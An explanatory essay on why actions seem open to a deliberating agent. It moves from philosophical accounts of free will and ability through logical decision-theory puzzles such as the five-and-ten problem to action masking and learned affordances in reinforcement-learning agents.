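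The decision theorist James Joyce and Jenann Ismael similarly hold that Tamsin's decision to go to bed is her belief *that she decides* to go to bed. The belief doesn't have to cause the decision, because they are the same thing. They compare this with promising. When someone says "I hereby promise", the words are the promise, so no earlier evidence about whether he would make it could show them to be false. Likewise, Ismael says that any evidence about an agent's coming decision is irrelevant, because the agent cannot be wrong about it. Joyce adds that the agent must believe that the decision will lead to the action.

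### Two objections

One problem Fernandes raises for Velleman, Joyce and Ismael is that their accounts give people epistemic freedom over ordinary beliefs as well as decisions. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed, and she believes it because she trusts him. Her desire to do what she expects to do is now enough to make her go to bed, so the belief makes itself true. If a belief that she will take a bath would also make itself true, she has epistemic freedom over both. But her belief that she will go to bed is an ordinary one, which she accepted on her partner's word as she might accept a weather forecast. So epistemic freedom can't explain why people feel free about their decisions in particular.

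The second problem is about justification. Once Tamsin believes she'll go to bed, her belief may be well supported, because she then knows that it will make itself true. It doesn't follow that she has good grounds for forming it. Fernandes adapts an example from the philosopher Rae Langton in which Tamsin's son Carlo is wondering what he will get for Christmas. In earlier years he got whatever he expected, because his mother found out what it was and bought it. If he comes to believe that he'll get a toy bear, he will get one. But before he forms any such belief, he has no more evidence for a bear than for a train set, so simply settling on the bear would be wishful thinking. This is true even if he learns how his mother chooses the presents.

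A defender might answer that Carlo may believe whatever he likes, because a belief needs no other grounds if it is certain to come true once formed. A third example raises a problem even if this is right. Raamy is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim into a certain river, he would do it. The river is full of crocodiles, and he is too terrified of them even to imagine the swim, let alone believe that it will happen. He knows all this about himself. The conditional "if I believed it, it would come true" holds for Raamy, but swimming doesn't seem open to him.

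Raamy's case resembles that of Lehrer's man, who would get a red sweet if he tried but can't try. Velleman needs to add that the agent seems able to form the belief. Fernandes points out that if we assume the agent seems able to believe either thing at will, we have already assumed that the agent seems able to decide either way. The justification then doesn't help explain why the choice seems free.

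### Not knowing what one will choose

Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan offer a simpler explanation, that options seem open partly because the agent doesn't yet know which she will choose. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, describes a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. When a companion asks whether he can take either branch, he says he can, depending on which he chooses. He can't yet tell which he will choose, and he isn't aware of anything that will cause him to choose one or the other, so as far as he can tell it is up to him.

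Kapitan takes the phrase "as far as I can tell" seriously. In simplified form, his analysis is that an action seems open to an agent if and only if:

1. she assumes that she would do it if she chose to, and not otherwise;
2. she assumes that nothing she believes settles whether she will do it.

Both conditions are necessary for an option to seem open. Nadia, in an ice-cream shop, knows that she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose it. But she dislikes the taste, it gives her a rash, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. She meets the first condition but not the second, so chocolate doesn't seem open to her. A man in a room with two doors believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. He may have no idea which door he will leave by, but he fails the first condition because he can't assume that he would leave by the left-hand door if he chose to. He can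 only deliberate about which door to try.

The second condition concerns belief rather than knowledge. Someone who believes that he won't fly to Copenhagen tomorrow doesn't deliberate about going, even if an emergency might still send him there. The condition also concerns what the agent takes himself to believe. At ten in the morning, Mr Hawkins decides to take his son bowling at three. By a quarter to three he has forgotten and starts wondering whether to play golf. Golf seems open to him because he has forgotten his plan. When his secretary reminds him, it may stop seeming open, though he still has his golf clubs and a free afternoon.

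Kapitan uses this analysis to answer philosophers who say that nobody can deliberate without assuming that her choice is undetermined. Peter van Inwagen, for example, wrote that people who reject free will contradict themselves with every deliberate word and act. But suppose an astrologer has convinced Nadia that she is already bound not to choose one particular flavour of the 32 other than chocolate, but hasn't told her which. She is hungry, has likes and dislikes, and will get a flavour only by choosing it, so she still has reason to think about which to order. Kapitan says this holds even if she believes that causes have already settled which flavour she will choose.

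Like Maisy at the safe, Nadia doesn't know enough to identify the option that matters. She can believe that there is one flavour she is bound to choose without believing this of any particular flavour. A determinist can therefore deliberate without contradicting herself.

Levi held that an agent can regard an action as an option only if her beliefs don't rule it out. He also claimed that she can't assign any probability to it while she deliberates. Such probabilities are usually measured by the bets a person will accept. If someone offers Anna £50 if she catches the train, the offer gives her a new reason to catch it, so her response can't show how likely she thought it was before. Fernandes replies that this shows only that bets are the wrong way to measure these probabilities. While she is still deciding, Anna could think she is 80 per cent likely to stay at home, and could take some meat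 out of the freezer for lunch. Fernandes therefore keeps only Levi's weaker condition, that the agent's beliefs don't rule the option out.

Suppose a reliable source tells Tamsin that she will go to bed, and she fully believes it. The rival accounts of Velleman, Joyce and Ismael imply that she can still sensibly deliberate about whether to go, while the ignorance account implies that she can't. If Tamsin seriously considers defying the prediction, she has probably stopped being sure that it is true. The case is therefore less damaging to the ignorance account than it first looks to the many people who will side with Velleman because they imagine hearing the prediction and defying it. Fernandes does not claim to have defended the ignorance account in full.

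### Spectators and agents

Ignorance of the outcome can't be the whole explanation. Someone waiting for a coin to land doesn't know whether it will be heads, but she doesn't feel that it is up to her. Huw Price's *The practical arrow* makes this point with angels borrowed from Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. Each angel sits on the shoulder of one person in Berlin and tries to predict what that person will do. The angels often fail, because people change their minds at the last minute. Sometimes an angel's presence affects what the person does, in ways the angel can't foresee. But the angels have no preferences about what happens and make no decisions, so they don't feel that they control it.

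Price asks us to imagine a mind related to its own body the way an angel is related to the Berliner it watches. Such a mind could know a great deal about itself and still be only a spectator. It would lack the relation to the future that an agent has when she decides to make something true instead of trying to find out whether it is. Kapitan's first condition supplies part of this relation, since Nadia assumes that what she eats depends on what she chooses.

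Ismael has also described how agents represent their own choices when they plan, and this helps to explain why imagining is so closely connected with openness. Let C be Anna's choice, with 1 for going and 0 for staying, and let T be whether she ends up on the train. For planning, she needs only one equation:

T = C

She sets C to 1 and imagines what follows, then sets it to 0 and does the same. She ignores whatever will make her choose, because it would not help her compare the results. A fuller model might include M, which is 1 if she wants her coffee more than the trip and 0 if she doesn't:

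C = 1 − M

If M is 1, C can only be 0. The two models are consistent, and Ismael compares them to a close view and a distant view of the same building. But Anna uses the first model when she deliberates, and it leaves C free to take either value. The philosopher Oisín Deery suggests that when people try to hold both models in mind at once, they feel a conflict and conclude that their experience is inconsistent with determinism. *The Experience of Free Agency* (Deery and Nahmias, 2023) sets out this proposal alongside several others.

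### What people report

Whether the experience is inconsistent with determinism depends on what it represents. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1984 that when we act, we sense that we could be doing something else with all other conditions the same. Adolf Grünbaum had reported in 1952 that we feel only that we could have acted differently if a different motive had prevailed. Both relied on introspection, so more introspection is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

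In a 2013 study by Deery, Bedke and Nichols, participants who were not philosophers chose between two charities and then said whether they had felt, while deciding, that they could choose either. Capes, in *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, reports that most of them said yes. That answer alone is consistent with both Searle's description and Grünbaum's. But when the researchers asked whether the experience was consistent with determinism, participants tended to say that it was not. In an earlier study, published in 2004 by Nahmias and three colleagues, participants instead described their experience in terms that fit determinism.

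Deery and Nahmias, who each worked on one of these studies, call the evidence mixed and extremely limited. They also note a dispute about which choices to study. Libertarians often focus on close calls, in which a person feels torn until the last moment. Some compatibilists answer that people feel freest when they have thought a choice through and are confident about what to do. We may therefore learn little about one kind of choice by studying the other.

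A more basic difficulty is that experience may not be able to conflict with determinism. Richard Holton says he has no idea what it would be like to experience an action as not causally determined. Tim Bayne thinks experience can no more represent determinism as false than it can represent the Taj Mahal's completion date. If they are right, participants who say their experience conflicts with determinism are adding something to that experience.

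Terry Horgan thinks that people can tell by introspection that they have no experience of being determined, and then wrongly infer that they experience being undetermined. Anna's experience can fail to present her choice as determined without presenting it as undetermined. Similarly, when she looks at the front of her kitchen clock, she doesn't see a battery, but she doesn't see that the clock has no battery either.

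Holton and Bayne may require too much. Capes mentions Andrew Sims's proposal that we experience more than one future as physically possible. Such an experience would be accurate only if determinism were false, even though it would not represent determinism itself. But it is hard to see how a person could tell, just by attending to her experience, that these futures are physically possible and not merely possible as far as she knows. A larger study would face the same problem, because it would still collect people's judgements about their experience.

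Deery has also argued that the experience of freedom could be accurate in one sense even if it represents choices as undetermined. He borrows the idea from David Chalmers's work on colour. A red apple looks as if it has a simple red quality spread over its surface, and physics gives us little reason to think anything has such a quality. We still distinguish seeing a red apple from hallucinating one, because apples have some property that normally causes experiences of red. Similarly, an experience of freedom might be accurate if the agent has whatever property normally goes with such experiences. Most people would then not be under a constant illusion. If that property is a capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, we can learn something about the agent's abilities from the experience, but if it is mainly being undecided, we learn only that she hasn't made up her mind.

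### How much the appearance proves

Spinoza wrote in the seventeenth century that people think themselves free because they are conscious of their actions and ignorant of the causes. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel later gave the example of a timid man in a hypnotist's audience who gets up and makes a speech. He is following instructions he received under hypnosis, but he may truthfully say that he felt completely free. Derk Pereboom concludes that feeling free is not very impressive evidence for undetermined choice, because we would feel that way even if unknown causes determined our choices.

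Capes answers that this isn't enough to discredit the feeling of freedom. Almost any experience could be misleading, and we don't stop trusting our eyes because hallucinations are possible. The timid man has a reason to distrust his feeling if he learns about the hypnosis, but most of us have no such reason. Capes therefore thinks the feeling gives some, though not conclusive, support to the belief that we have free will. He also points out that the feeling isn't always present. When his small son is about to run in front of a bus, pulling the boy back doesn't seem to Capes like one option among several.

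Capes is right that the mere possibility of error doesn't discredit an experience, but the ignorance account gives a stronger reason for doubt. When someone sees an apple, the apple normally helps cause her experience, and she usually wouldn't have the experience without it. According to the ignorance account, an action seems open because the agent hasn't ruled it out and assumes that it depends on her choice. She can meet both conditions even if she can't perform the action. Lehrer's man may meet them before he discovers his aversion, and Anna met them on the morning of the signal fault.

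The usual way to measure how strongly an appearance supports an ability is to divide the chance of the appearance when the ability is present by its chance when the ability is absent. Suppose that on 100 mornings Anna has heard nothing about cancellations, and that the train runs on 98 of them. Catching it seems open to her on all 100, whether or not the train runs, so the ratio is 1 and this feeling leaves the odds that she can catch the train at 98 to 2. Her confidence is still reasonable, but it rests on the railway's record and her knowledge of the walk.

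## How a decision procedure uses actions it will not take

A chess program may examine millions of moves before it plays one. With the same settings and no randomness, it will play the same move in that position every time, so it was never going to play any of the others. It still has to examine them, because it chooses its move by comparing the alternatives.

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that human choice works in a similar way, and that "could" gets its meaning from this process. He starts from *forward chaining*, a simple planning method. The program has a description of the present state, a list of actions, and a way of predicting what each action leads to. In outline, it does the following:

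1. Mark every action on the list as reachable, without testing it.
2. Predict the state each action would lead to, and mark that state reachable too.
3. Repeat from each newly marked state.
4. Rank the reachable states and return the first action on a path to the best one.

A planner can combine known routes into longer ones. Someone who knows how to drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, knows a way to get from San Jose to Berkeley. A planner can also rule out many states at once. Suppose the goal is to cover a board with dominoes, each of which must cover one grey square and one yellow. If the board has more grey squares than yellow, no arrangement will work, so the planner can stop searching.

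Yudkowsky thinks the human brain has an instinctive planner of this kind, and that "could" refers to the label it puts on reachable states. When the planner has labeled a state reachable, the person feels that she could go there any time she wanted. The planner gives actions this label automatically, since otherwise it would have nothing to search. "I can break the window" then follows from "I can throw the rock" and the prediction that the rock would break the glass.

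This sense of "could" is compatible with determinism. A man at the edge of a cliff could jump, because jumping is among his actions and he would fall if he chose it, even if the way his brain works makes it physically impossible that he will. Yudkowsky distinguishes this "could" from one that expresses a chance, as in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which doesn't mean that the speaker could have one whenever he wanted to.

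A program can't skip the comparison and directly return the action it was always going to return, because the comparison is what identifies that action. Levi's condition is that a deliberating agent must not have ruled an option out. The program meets a similar condition, since its choice isn't available to it until the comparison ends.

### When the label is wrong

Suppose a robot has "throw the rock" on its action list, but its arm broke overnight and no sensor detected the damage. The planner still marks throwing the rock as reachable, and therefore marks breaking the window as reachable too. Both labels are now false, although the same computation produced correct labels yesterday. The labels follow from the robot's model of its abilities, so they amount to beliefs, and whether they are true depends on the arm.

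An agent can also have an ability that its planning has not labeled. The man locked out of his house was able to climb through the back window, but until he remembered it, his planning contained no path indoors. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Scott Aaronson made the related point that our internal algorithms might never enumerate possibilities such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. People would presumably still say they could do it, so "could" has to cover paths they would find if they looked.

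Several readers objected that Yudkowsky had explained why people feel they could do something, but had not shown that they ever could. One of them, writing as "poke", compared the account to saying that Mars could be anywhere in its orbit "if it wanted to", which means only that Mars could be elsewhere if Mars were different. Yudkowsky replied to his critics that "could" has a different sense in "I could have chosen differently", one that doesn't require the other choice to have been physically possible. Another reader called that a matter of definition.

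The comparison with Mars is weaker than it looks, because a person's wants help determine what she does, while no wish helps determine where a planet goes. Yudkowsky also gives a condition for when "I could achieve X" is true, by recommending that it be replaced with "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". That statement is false for the robot with the broken arm, whatever its planner has marked.

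This account is close to the conditional analysis of ability, and one commenter identified it as classical compatibilism. Like that analysis, it has trouble with Lehrer's example of a man with an aversion to red sweets, because it explains why he thinks he can take one but not why he can't.

The computer scientist Gary Drescher had defended a similar view in *Good and Real* (2006). He distinguishes machines that follow fixed rules for what to do in each situation from *choice machines*, which work out what would follow from several actions and act on the comparison. In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he described people as choice machines and argued that even a deterministic universe has room for choices. In a review of the book, Clark remarks that people who hear that they are fully caused often suspect fatalism. Whether a person looks before crossing a road helps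 determine what happens to him, and a fatalist who doesn't look because the outcome is already settled overlooks this.

Yudkowsky's post is mainly about what the label feels like. Drescher is more concerned with when an outcome counts as achievable by acting. He argues that an action may be a means to an end it doesn't cause. That claim becomes important when an agent meets a copy of itself.

### Five dollars or ten

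Both accounts rely on predictions of the form "if I did Y, X would follow". An engineer can supply these predictions for a simple planner, but they are much harder to define for an agent that can reason about its own source code, because such an agent may be able to prove what it will do.

Many particular programs are easy to predict, even though no single method can predict every program. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, a post that its author published without endorsing it, argues that if a subroutine revealed a program's choice in advance, the program could then do something else. As a commenter answered, this rules out only a method that works for every program.

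Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes a program called "world" that runs a program called "agent" and returns a score. The agent has the source code of both. It searches for proofs of statements such as "if the agent returns 1, the world returns 1,000,000", then takes the action with the highest proven score. Slepnev called this a workable concept of "could" for a deterministic program. The agent compares several actions even though it has complete information about itself.

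The weakness comes from how ordinary logic treats "if". The statement "p → q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. For example, "If 1,763 is prime, then Anna can fly" is true because 1,763 is not prime. So if an agent is not going to take some action, every statement of the form "if the agent takes that action, then q" is true.

The *five-and-ten problem* shows how this can go wrong. In the version in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, an agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and only the money matters. Let A be the bill it takes and U the money it ends up with, so that U always equals A. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of this form, where x and y are amounts of money:

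(A = 5 → U = x) ∧ (A = 10 → U = y)

If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to take the $10, since no honest comparison favours the $5. But let S be the following statement:

(A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0)

The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
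2. The agent then has $5, so the left half of S is true.
3. "A = 10" is false, so the right half of S is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the two programs' code, so the agent's proof system can prove the statement in step 4.
6. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Step 6 uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a proof system can prove the conditional "if S has a proof, S is true", then it can prove S. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system will accept that conditional for every S, yet the system itself can prove it only for statements it can also prove outright. The system usually has no independent way to prove the conditional. In the five-and-ten problem it does, because the agent acts on the proof and so makes S true. Velleman's doctor was in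 a similar position, because the nurse acted on whatever he said about the patient's destination and so made it true.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument may confuse "S is provable" with "this search finds a proof of S". This matters if the search stops early, so *Embedded Agency* claims only that the agent takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

Everything the agent has proved is true, but it mistakenly treats "A = 10 → U = 0" as a prediction of what it would get by taking the $10, when it would have got $10. *Embedded Agency* calls such a proof *spurious*. More thought won't correct the mistake, and neither will experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what happens.

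The example seems rigged, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. If it instead acted on the shortest proof comparing the two, it would take the $10, because the ordinary proof is very short. But *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher* points out that when the better action leads to its payoff through a long calculation, a spurious proof may be shorter than the ordinary one, because only the ordinary proof has to follow the calculation. The spurious proof could still lead to the right choice by accident, if the calculation happened to end in a payoff of zero.

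### Reasoning from an impossible choice

The world program in Slepnev's example takes no input, so its result is as fixed as the sum of 2 and 3. *Controlling constant programs* still describes the agent as controlling that result. Under the definition of control used so far, this requires that the result would, in some sense, have been different if the agent had returned something else. But if the agent's code determines that it returns 5, it is logically impossible for that code to return 10. A conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible is called a *counterpossible*.

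*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses a game between two identical programs to explain why an agent needs such conditionals. Each program must cooperate or defect without communicating with the other. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

The standard method, *causal decision theory*, changes the agent's action in a model and holds fixed everything the action doesn't cause. The other program then cooperates with some fixed probability p. Cooperating is worth 2p on average and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects. But identical deterministic programs always do the same thing, so they can only get 2 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. Many decision theorists still defend defection. Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should cooperate,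 which fits Drescher's view that an action can be a means to something it doesn't cause.

They therefore turn to *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent considers changing the output of the algorithm that both programs run. They describe two ways to make this precise.

One method uses a graph with a node for the algorithm and arrows from it to each program's action. The agent sets the node to "cooperate", follows the arrows, does the same for "defect", and compares the results. This gives the right answer once somebody has drawn the graph, but no general method exists for drawing it. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in the other program, even if that program were written in a different language. If the opponent copied the agent only 80 per cent of the time, the graph would have to include that. It is also unclear how a change at one node should affect algorithms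 that merely correlate with the agent's, such as another agent's imperfect model of it.

In the other approach, which needs no graph, the agent lists the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through the actions and returns the first one for which it can prove "if my algorithm returns this action, this outcome follows". With the twin, it finds no proof that either action yields 3, then proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

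The method depends on such proofs existing, so it has trouble with chance events. Checking whether they exist would also require an impossible kind of computer, but Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a practical program. Their more serious objection is that the method can select the wrong action as best. Suppose a program always returns Low, and the outcome would be 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. Because the program provably never returns Med, "if it returns Med, the outcome is 3" is provable. If the method considers Med before High, it wrongly selects Med.

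The same mistake doesn't arise when the agent uses this method to evaluate its own choice. If it could prove that it would not take Med, it could also prove that Med leads to the best outcome, so it would take Med or some other action that provably leads there. Taking Med would contradict the proof. The agent therefore gets the best outcome it can prove an action leads to, but the method is still unreliable for judging what other programs could have achieved.

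### Repairs

Several proposed repairs stop an agent from proving that it won't take an action. Under the *chicken rule*, an agent that proves it won't do something immediately does it, so a reliable proof system can't contain such a proof. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof of S would lead to a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent would take it. The rule works only if the search for these proofs goes far enough. It is also dangerous if the proof system is flawed, because a false proof that the agent won't do something disastrous would make the agent do it.

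A conditional can mislead even without such a proof. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 1 pays 10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove from those axioms that action 1 pays 10. Almost all mathematicians believe the axioms are consistent, in which case action 1 would pay 10.

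Yet the axioms imply that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. The agent would take that action only after proving that it yields 10, and from this it could prove that the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that such axioms can prove their own consistency only if they are inconsistent, in which case action 1 yields 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The chicken rule wouldn't help, because the axioms can't prove that the agent will avoid action 1.

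Another approach replaces proofs with probabilities. The probability of outcome B given action A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain that it won't do A, this is zero divided by zero, so the agent needs some doubt about what it will do. *Embedded Agency* explains why a little doubt is not enough, using the example of a robot that turns right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and otherwise turns left. When the robot predicts what would happen if it turned right, it is predicting what would happen if it were damaged, so it keeps turning left.

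To get better evidence, the agent can occasionally take each action at random, which is called *epsilon-exploration*. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats it as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The agent does worse each time it tries a bad action, and it must be unable to predict when it will explore. Exploring also shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. A security guard who steals once on a random impulse may get away with it, but an employer who could tell in advance that he was the sort of person who steals would not have hired him.

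*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent consider altered copies of itself, each built to take one of the available actions at this decision. A copy built to take the $10 gets $10 without contradiction. But an altered copy is no longer identical to the agent's twin. If the twin's behaviour stays fixed while the copy's changes, the agent is again using causal decision theory and will defect.

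An agent can avoid the five-and-ten problem by not comparing actions. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* considers an agent that acts as soon as it proves that some action will achieve a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7. It needs a proof only about the action it takes, so the "if" part of the statement it proves is true and the conclusion holds. But it may get less than it could. With a goal of at least $3, it might take the $5. If it starts with the $10 as a fallback and looks for a provable improvement, the original problem returns, because it may prove that the fallback yields $1 and take the $5.

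People have no trouble taking the $10, and *Embedded Agency* concludes that human decision-making is doing something we don't yet understand. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz notes that we consider only what a choice would lead to and ignore what would have led to it. For example, Jack can take the bus for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but that is no reason to hire it.

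Determinism makes this hard to state as a theory. In Schwarz's example, Jocasta believes that certain deterministic laws are true and says so when asked. On Lewis's theory, if she had said "no", the laws would have been false, so her answer would have been correct. A theory that holds the laws fixed and changes the past instead has the same problem when the question is about a past event. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* offers a theory on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different.

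### Which actions belong on the list

All these methods start with a list of actions, and the robot with the broken arm had one on its list that it couldn't perform. Schwarz raises a puzzle about what the list should contain. When we judge what someone ought to do given her information, two agents with the same information should get the same verdict. We also don't say that people ought to do what they can't. Together, these principles seem to imply that an agent's information must settle what she can do, but people are often wrong about what they can do.

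Schwarz develops the puzzle with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A relieves the symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one cures the patient and the other kills him, but Jill doesn't know which is which. She ought to give drug A. In a variant, someone has secretly put drug C in drug A's packaging and thrown drug A away, so Jill can no longer give drug A. Schwarz thinks she ought to give the drug in drug A's packaging, which she can do.

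That description may be wrong too, because the package could be empty, or Jill could be about to have a seizure. Each new doubt leads to a more cautious description of her option, until the description is only that she tries. Schwarz calls such minimal acts "willings". Even these might be unavailable. If Lehrer's man can't bring himself to try to take a red sweet and doesn't know this, he can't tell from his evidence which willings he can perform. Schwarz doubts that phobias work this way. He thinks they make an act very unattractive but leave it available as an option.

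His solution comes from designing a robot. If "raise the left arm" is on its action list, the list will be wrong whenever a wall blocks the arm. A better design gives the robot basic commands, X₁, X₂ and so on, and stores separately what each is likely to cause. X₂ sends current down a particular wire, which usually raises the left arm but makes it press against the wall if one is in the way. The robot chooses among commands, and uncertainty about walls and motors affects only its predictions. Those predictions don't need to cover what causes a command, so the robot won't reason backward as Jack would if he hired the limousine to become rich.

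With this design, the robot with the broken arm keeps X₂ on its list but has to change its prediction that X₂ will raise the arm. So an agent's evidence doesn't have to settle what it can do in the ordinary sense. The robot can treat every command as available without evidence, but only because the commands don't describe anything in the world, which is why Schwarz calls willings fictions. If the battery is low, the robot may choose X₂ and no current will flow.

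An agent needs evidence to know that it can raise an arm, and Schwarz thinks most of that evidence comes from past successes and failures. The robot can try commands at random and record what happens. If it has lifted a range of lighter and heavier weights, it can reasonably expect to lift an 18-kilogram one.

Schwarz doubts that merely seeing an action as possible adds much to this evidence. He imagines someone who wakes from surgery unsure whether she can still move her arms. A door knob would look just as easy to grab whether or not the operation succeeded, so its appearance shouldn't change her estimate.

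## How learned agents represent what they can do

Schwarz's robot starts with a list of commands and learns from experience what each one does. Engineers similarly give most reinforcement-learning agents a fixed list of actions. Training then shapes the policy, which is usually a *neural network*, a program that computes its output through layers of adjustable numbers. The actions that will work change from one moment to the next, and either the designer keeps track of this or the agent has to learn it.

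### Lists and masks

An agent in the video game Dota 2 has a list of 1,837,080 actions, most of which are impossible at any given moment. For example, it can't buy an item without enough gold. Designers often block the impossible actions at each step with an *action mask*, a filter based on the rules of the game.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains masking with an example of four actions. The network gives each action a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If all four scores are 1, each action has a probability of 0.25. If the rules forbid one action, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability falls to practically zero, and the other three get a third each. When an action earns a reward, training raises its score and lowers those of the other allowed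 actions, but it doesn't change the forbidden action's score, so the network learns nothing about that action at that step.

Huang and Ontañón tested masks in a simple strategy game in which agents harvest resources. On a map of 576 squares, usually only two squares held something the agent could command. Agents trained with a mask reached an average return of 40, while those trained with penalties for invalid choices averaged at most 1 on every map except the smallest. But when the researchers removed the mask after training, the average return on the 576-square map fell to about 17. In games of at most 200 steps, the agents tried about 150 times to command something that wasn't there.

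In another game the loss was total. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents in Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting with 43 actions. These are the average returns for one of their network designs:

| Training | With the game's mask | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Mask | 45.6 | −0.9 |
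| Mask, plus practice at predicting which actions are valid | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The agent in the middle row played well only because the game blocked its invalid choices. Huang and Ontañón's agents may have coped better without their mask because it covered only two of the eight parts of each action, so they had to learn the rest. The agent in the bottom row learned to predict from its observations whether each action was valid, and used those predictions as its own mask once the game's mask was gone.

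Training without a mask caused a different problem. An agent in Craftax has to go down staircases, but the "descend" action is useless everywhere else. Training repeatedly lowered the action's score as the agent wandered through corridors. Because the network uses the same parameters in every situation, the score also fell at staircases the agent had not yet reached. The probability of descending at a staircase started at 1 in 43 and dropped below 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames. It took more than 100 million frames to climb back above 1 in 100.

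During that time, an agent standing on a staircase would have gone down if it had selected "descend". It was rather like Lehrer's man with the red sweets, except that further training could correct the agent's behavior. A policy's probabilities are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do. An action with a very low probability may be impossible, possible but pointless, or, like "descend", useful but suppressed.

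### Learning which actions work

In the 1970s the psychologist James Gibson introduced the word *affordance* for a possibility of action that an environment offers to a particular creature. Water affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal. Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, turned the idea into a definition for reinforcement learning. They start with an *intent*, which is the result that an action is supposed to have. For "move left", the intent might be that the agent ends up one cell to the left. The action is afforded in state *s* if the intended result is close enough to the real one:

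d(I(s), P(s)) ≤ ε

Here I(s) gives the intended probability of each next state, P(s) gives the actual probability, d measures the distance between them on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest distance allowed. If "move left" works 8 times in 10 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, the distance is 0.2, so the action is afforded if ε is 0.2 or more. Next to the left-hand wall, "move left" never works, so the distance is 1 and the action is not afforded for any ε below 1.

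This definition of an affordance resembles Jaster's success view, since on both, an action is within an agent's power if it works often enough. Unlike Jaster's view, the definition applies to one state at a time, so it is closer to specific ability than to general ability. It also doesn't depend on the agent's motives, so a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that would be better off going to sleep.

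Khetarpal and colleagues showed that a small network could learn affordances from random movement. Their agent moved around a square box divided by a wall it could not cross. After each move, a program recorded which of four intents the agent had achieved: going left, right, up or down. The network learned to predict these results from the agent's position and action. When there was a wall close to the agent's right, the network correctly predicted that a push to the right would achieve none of the intents.

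The researchers then trained two kinds of world model on the same movements. One learned to predict the result of every action, while the other used the affordance network to leave out actions that achieved nothing. When tested on a longer push than any in training, the first kind sometimes predicted that the agent would pass through the wall. The second kind made no prediction, because the affordance network had already classified the push as one that would fail.

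The main limitation is that the designer chose the intents. An agent that has learned only about movement can predict whether it can go left, but it cannot represent that it could open a window. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that agents might also learn intents from data.

A long list of possible actions also makes planning slow, and affordances can shorten the list. Suppose that only one sequence of five actions will solve a task. An agent with 20 actions to choose from at each step has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, but only 1,024 if it considers just four afforded actions at each step. If it wrongly leaves out an action in the correct sequence, though, it cannot find the solution, just as the man locked out of his house could not get in until he thought of the window.

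Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that moved blocks around a table. A language model predicted what each action would do. When the search considered every action, it never found a reward within its limit of four simulations, and the arm failed to complete the task. When the language model first proposed a list of affordances, the arm finished in five steps on average. With a correct list written by the researchers, it needed two. These averages come from only four runs, but they suggest that errors in the language model's list made the arm take extra steps.

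In a separate test, the researchers gave the search a perfect simulator but made its affordances less accurate. The search failed badly, even though every predicted result was correct. They propose keeping a small probability of trying actions that the affordances exclude. This slows the search somewhat, but means it can recover when an action has been wrongly excluded.

The 2026 paper also contains a theorem about agents that have no separate list of affordances. Roughly, if a deterministic agent comes close to the best possible success rate on a wide range of long tasks, an observer could work out from its choices what its afforded actions lead to. For an agent whose success rate is within 10 percentage points of the best on tasks of up to 100 steps, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is about 5.5 percentage points. The theorem doesn't cover actions that were never afforded.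 It also doesn't show that the agent's network uses a model of what actions lead to when it chooses. Researchers can find that out only by looking inside the network.

### What the agent affects

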